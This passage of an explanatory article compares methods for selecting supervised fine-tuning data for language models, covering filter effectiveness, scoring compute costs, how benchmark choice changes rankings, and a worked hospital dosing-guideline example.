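The gradient-based method removed more of the risky examples than the activation-based one but left twice as much misalignment. Some bad examples do more harm than others, so the number removed is a poor measure of how well a filter works.

Rosser and Lee suggest that most of the seven behaviors were already in the model before SFT, as part of an assistant persona that almost any chat data can bring out. Training on coding problems alone produced most of them but didn't increase refusal. Refusal appeared when they added refusal examples to the coding data.

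This suggests that removing an example may have more effect when it conflicts with the base model's behavior, because the model may have less to learn from examples of what it would do anyway. The pattern isn't reliable, though, since SFT also seemed to teach the model to validate feelings, yet filtering didn't stop it. The experiments also used a scaled-down version of OLMo's real training.

### What developers filter out

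Developers of openly documented models tend to filter by answer quality and adjust the mix of data types. For *ZGCM-1* (2026), an open model for math and search, the developers kept 1,307,175 of 2,268,178 candidate reasoning examples (58%). Each example needed a reliable final answer and complete, useful reasoning. The criteria did not include whether the base model already agreed with the answer. The developers also limited the share of long reasoning examples, because too many made the model worse at following instructions.

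Other developers favor harder material. In *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025), training on about 2% of a reasoning dataset, chosen for its long answers, gave better results than training on the full dataset. Three-quarters of that subset was math, so the different mix of subjects may explain some of the improvement, particularly on math tests.

Curated data doesn't always beat a random sample. Ivison and colleagues compared the official training mixes of two open models, TÜLU 2 and TÜLU 3, with balanced random samples of the same size from the unfiltered data. Training on the official mix scored 2.0 points higher than the random sample for TÜLU 2 and 1.4 points lower for TÜLU 3.

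### The cost of scoring

Selection saves compute only if scoring uses less than the training it avoids. By the usual estimate, producing or reading a token takes a third as much compute as training on it. KDS generates 490,000 answers for its pool of 49,000 examples. If these are about as long as the given answers, generating them takes as much compute as training on 163,000 examples, more than the 147,000 in three passes over the full dataset. KDS may still be worth using for a better model, but it doesn't save compute. Running the quality filter first would reduce the amount it uses.

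*Chasing Random* (2024) found that selecting data often takes more compute than fine-tuning on the full dataset. RDS+ needs only one pass over the pool, but Ivison and colleagues found that it was worth the compute only when selecting about 326,000 examples or more.

Quality grades from an outside model can be reused for any base model, but agreement scores have to be recalculated for each one because they measure what that model knows. Methods based on similarity are easier to transfer between models. Nayak and colleagues found that models with as few as 135 million parameters could choose training examples for much larger ones.

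Scoring with the target model doesn't guarantee a good selection either. In *PPL-Factory* (2026), training Llama3.1-8B on the 10% of math examples with the highest perplexity gave 59.7% accuracy, compared with 65.7% for a random 10%. The best selection rule changed with model size, task and the percentage of data kept, so a developer can't assume that the best rule in someone else's comparison will also be best for their own setup.

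### Which test decides the winner

Which selection method scores higher can depend on the test. With 326,000 examples, IFD scored 57.4 on AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares chat responses, while balanced random selection scored 43.2. On SQuAD, a reading test with short answers, IFD scored 17.0 and balanced random selection scored 87.9.

Scores taken right after SFT can also mislead developers who plan further training. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) found that these scores can favor simpler or more uniform data and don't reliably predict how much a model will gain from reinforcement learning. A filter that removes hard examples could score well right after SFT but leave the model less prepared for further training.

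For the hospital with the new dosing guideline, KDS would probably leave out the examples with the new dose, but it might still look like an excellent choice if the hospital used a general medical exam as its test. Given a few questions about the guideline, RDS+ would find examples on the right topic, but it might select the old dose along with the new one because the texts are so similar. LESS should distinguish them better, since the two doses push the model's predictions in opposite directions. With any of these methods, the hospital would need test questions about the new dose to find out whether the model had learned it.
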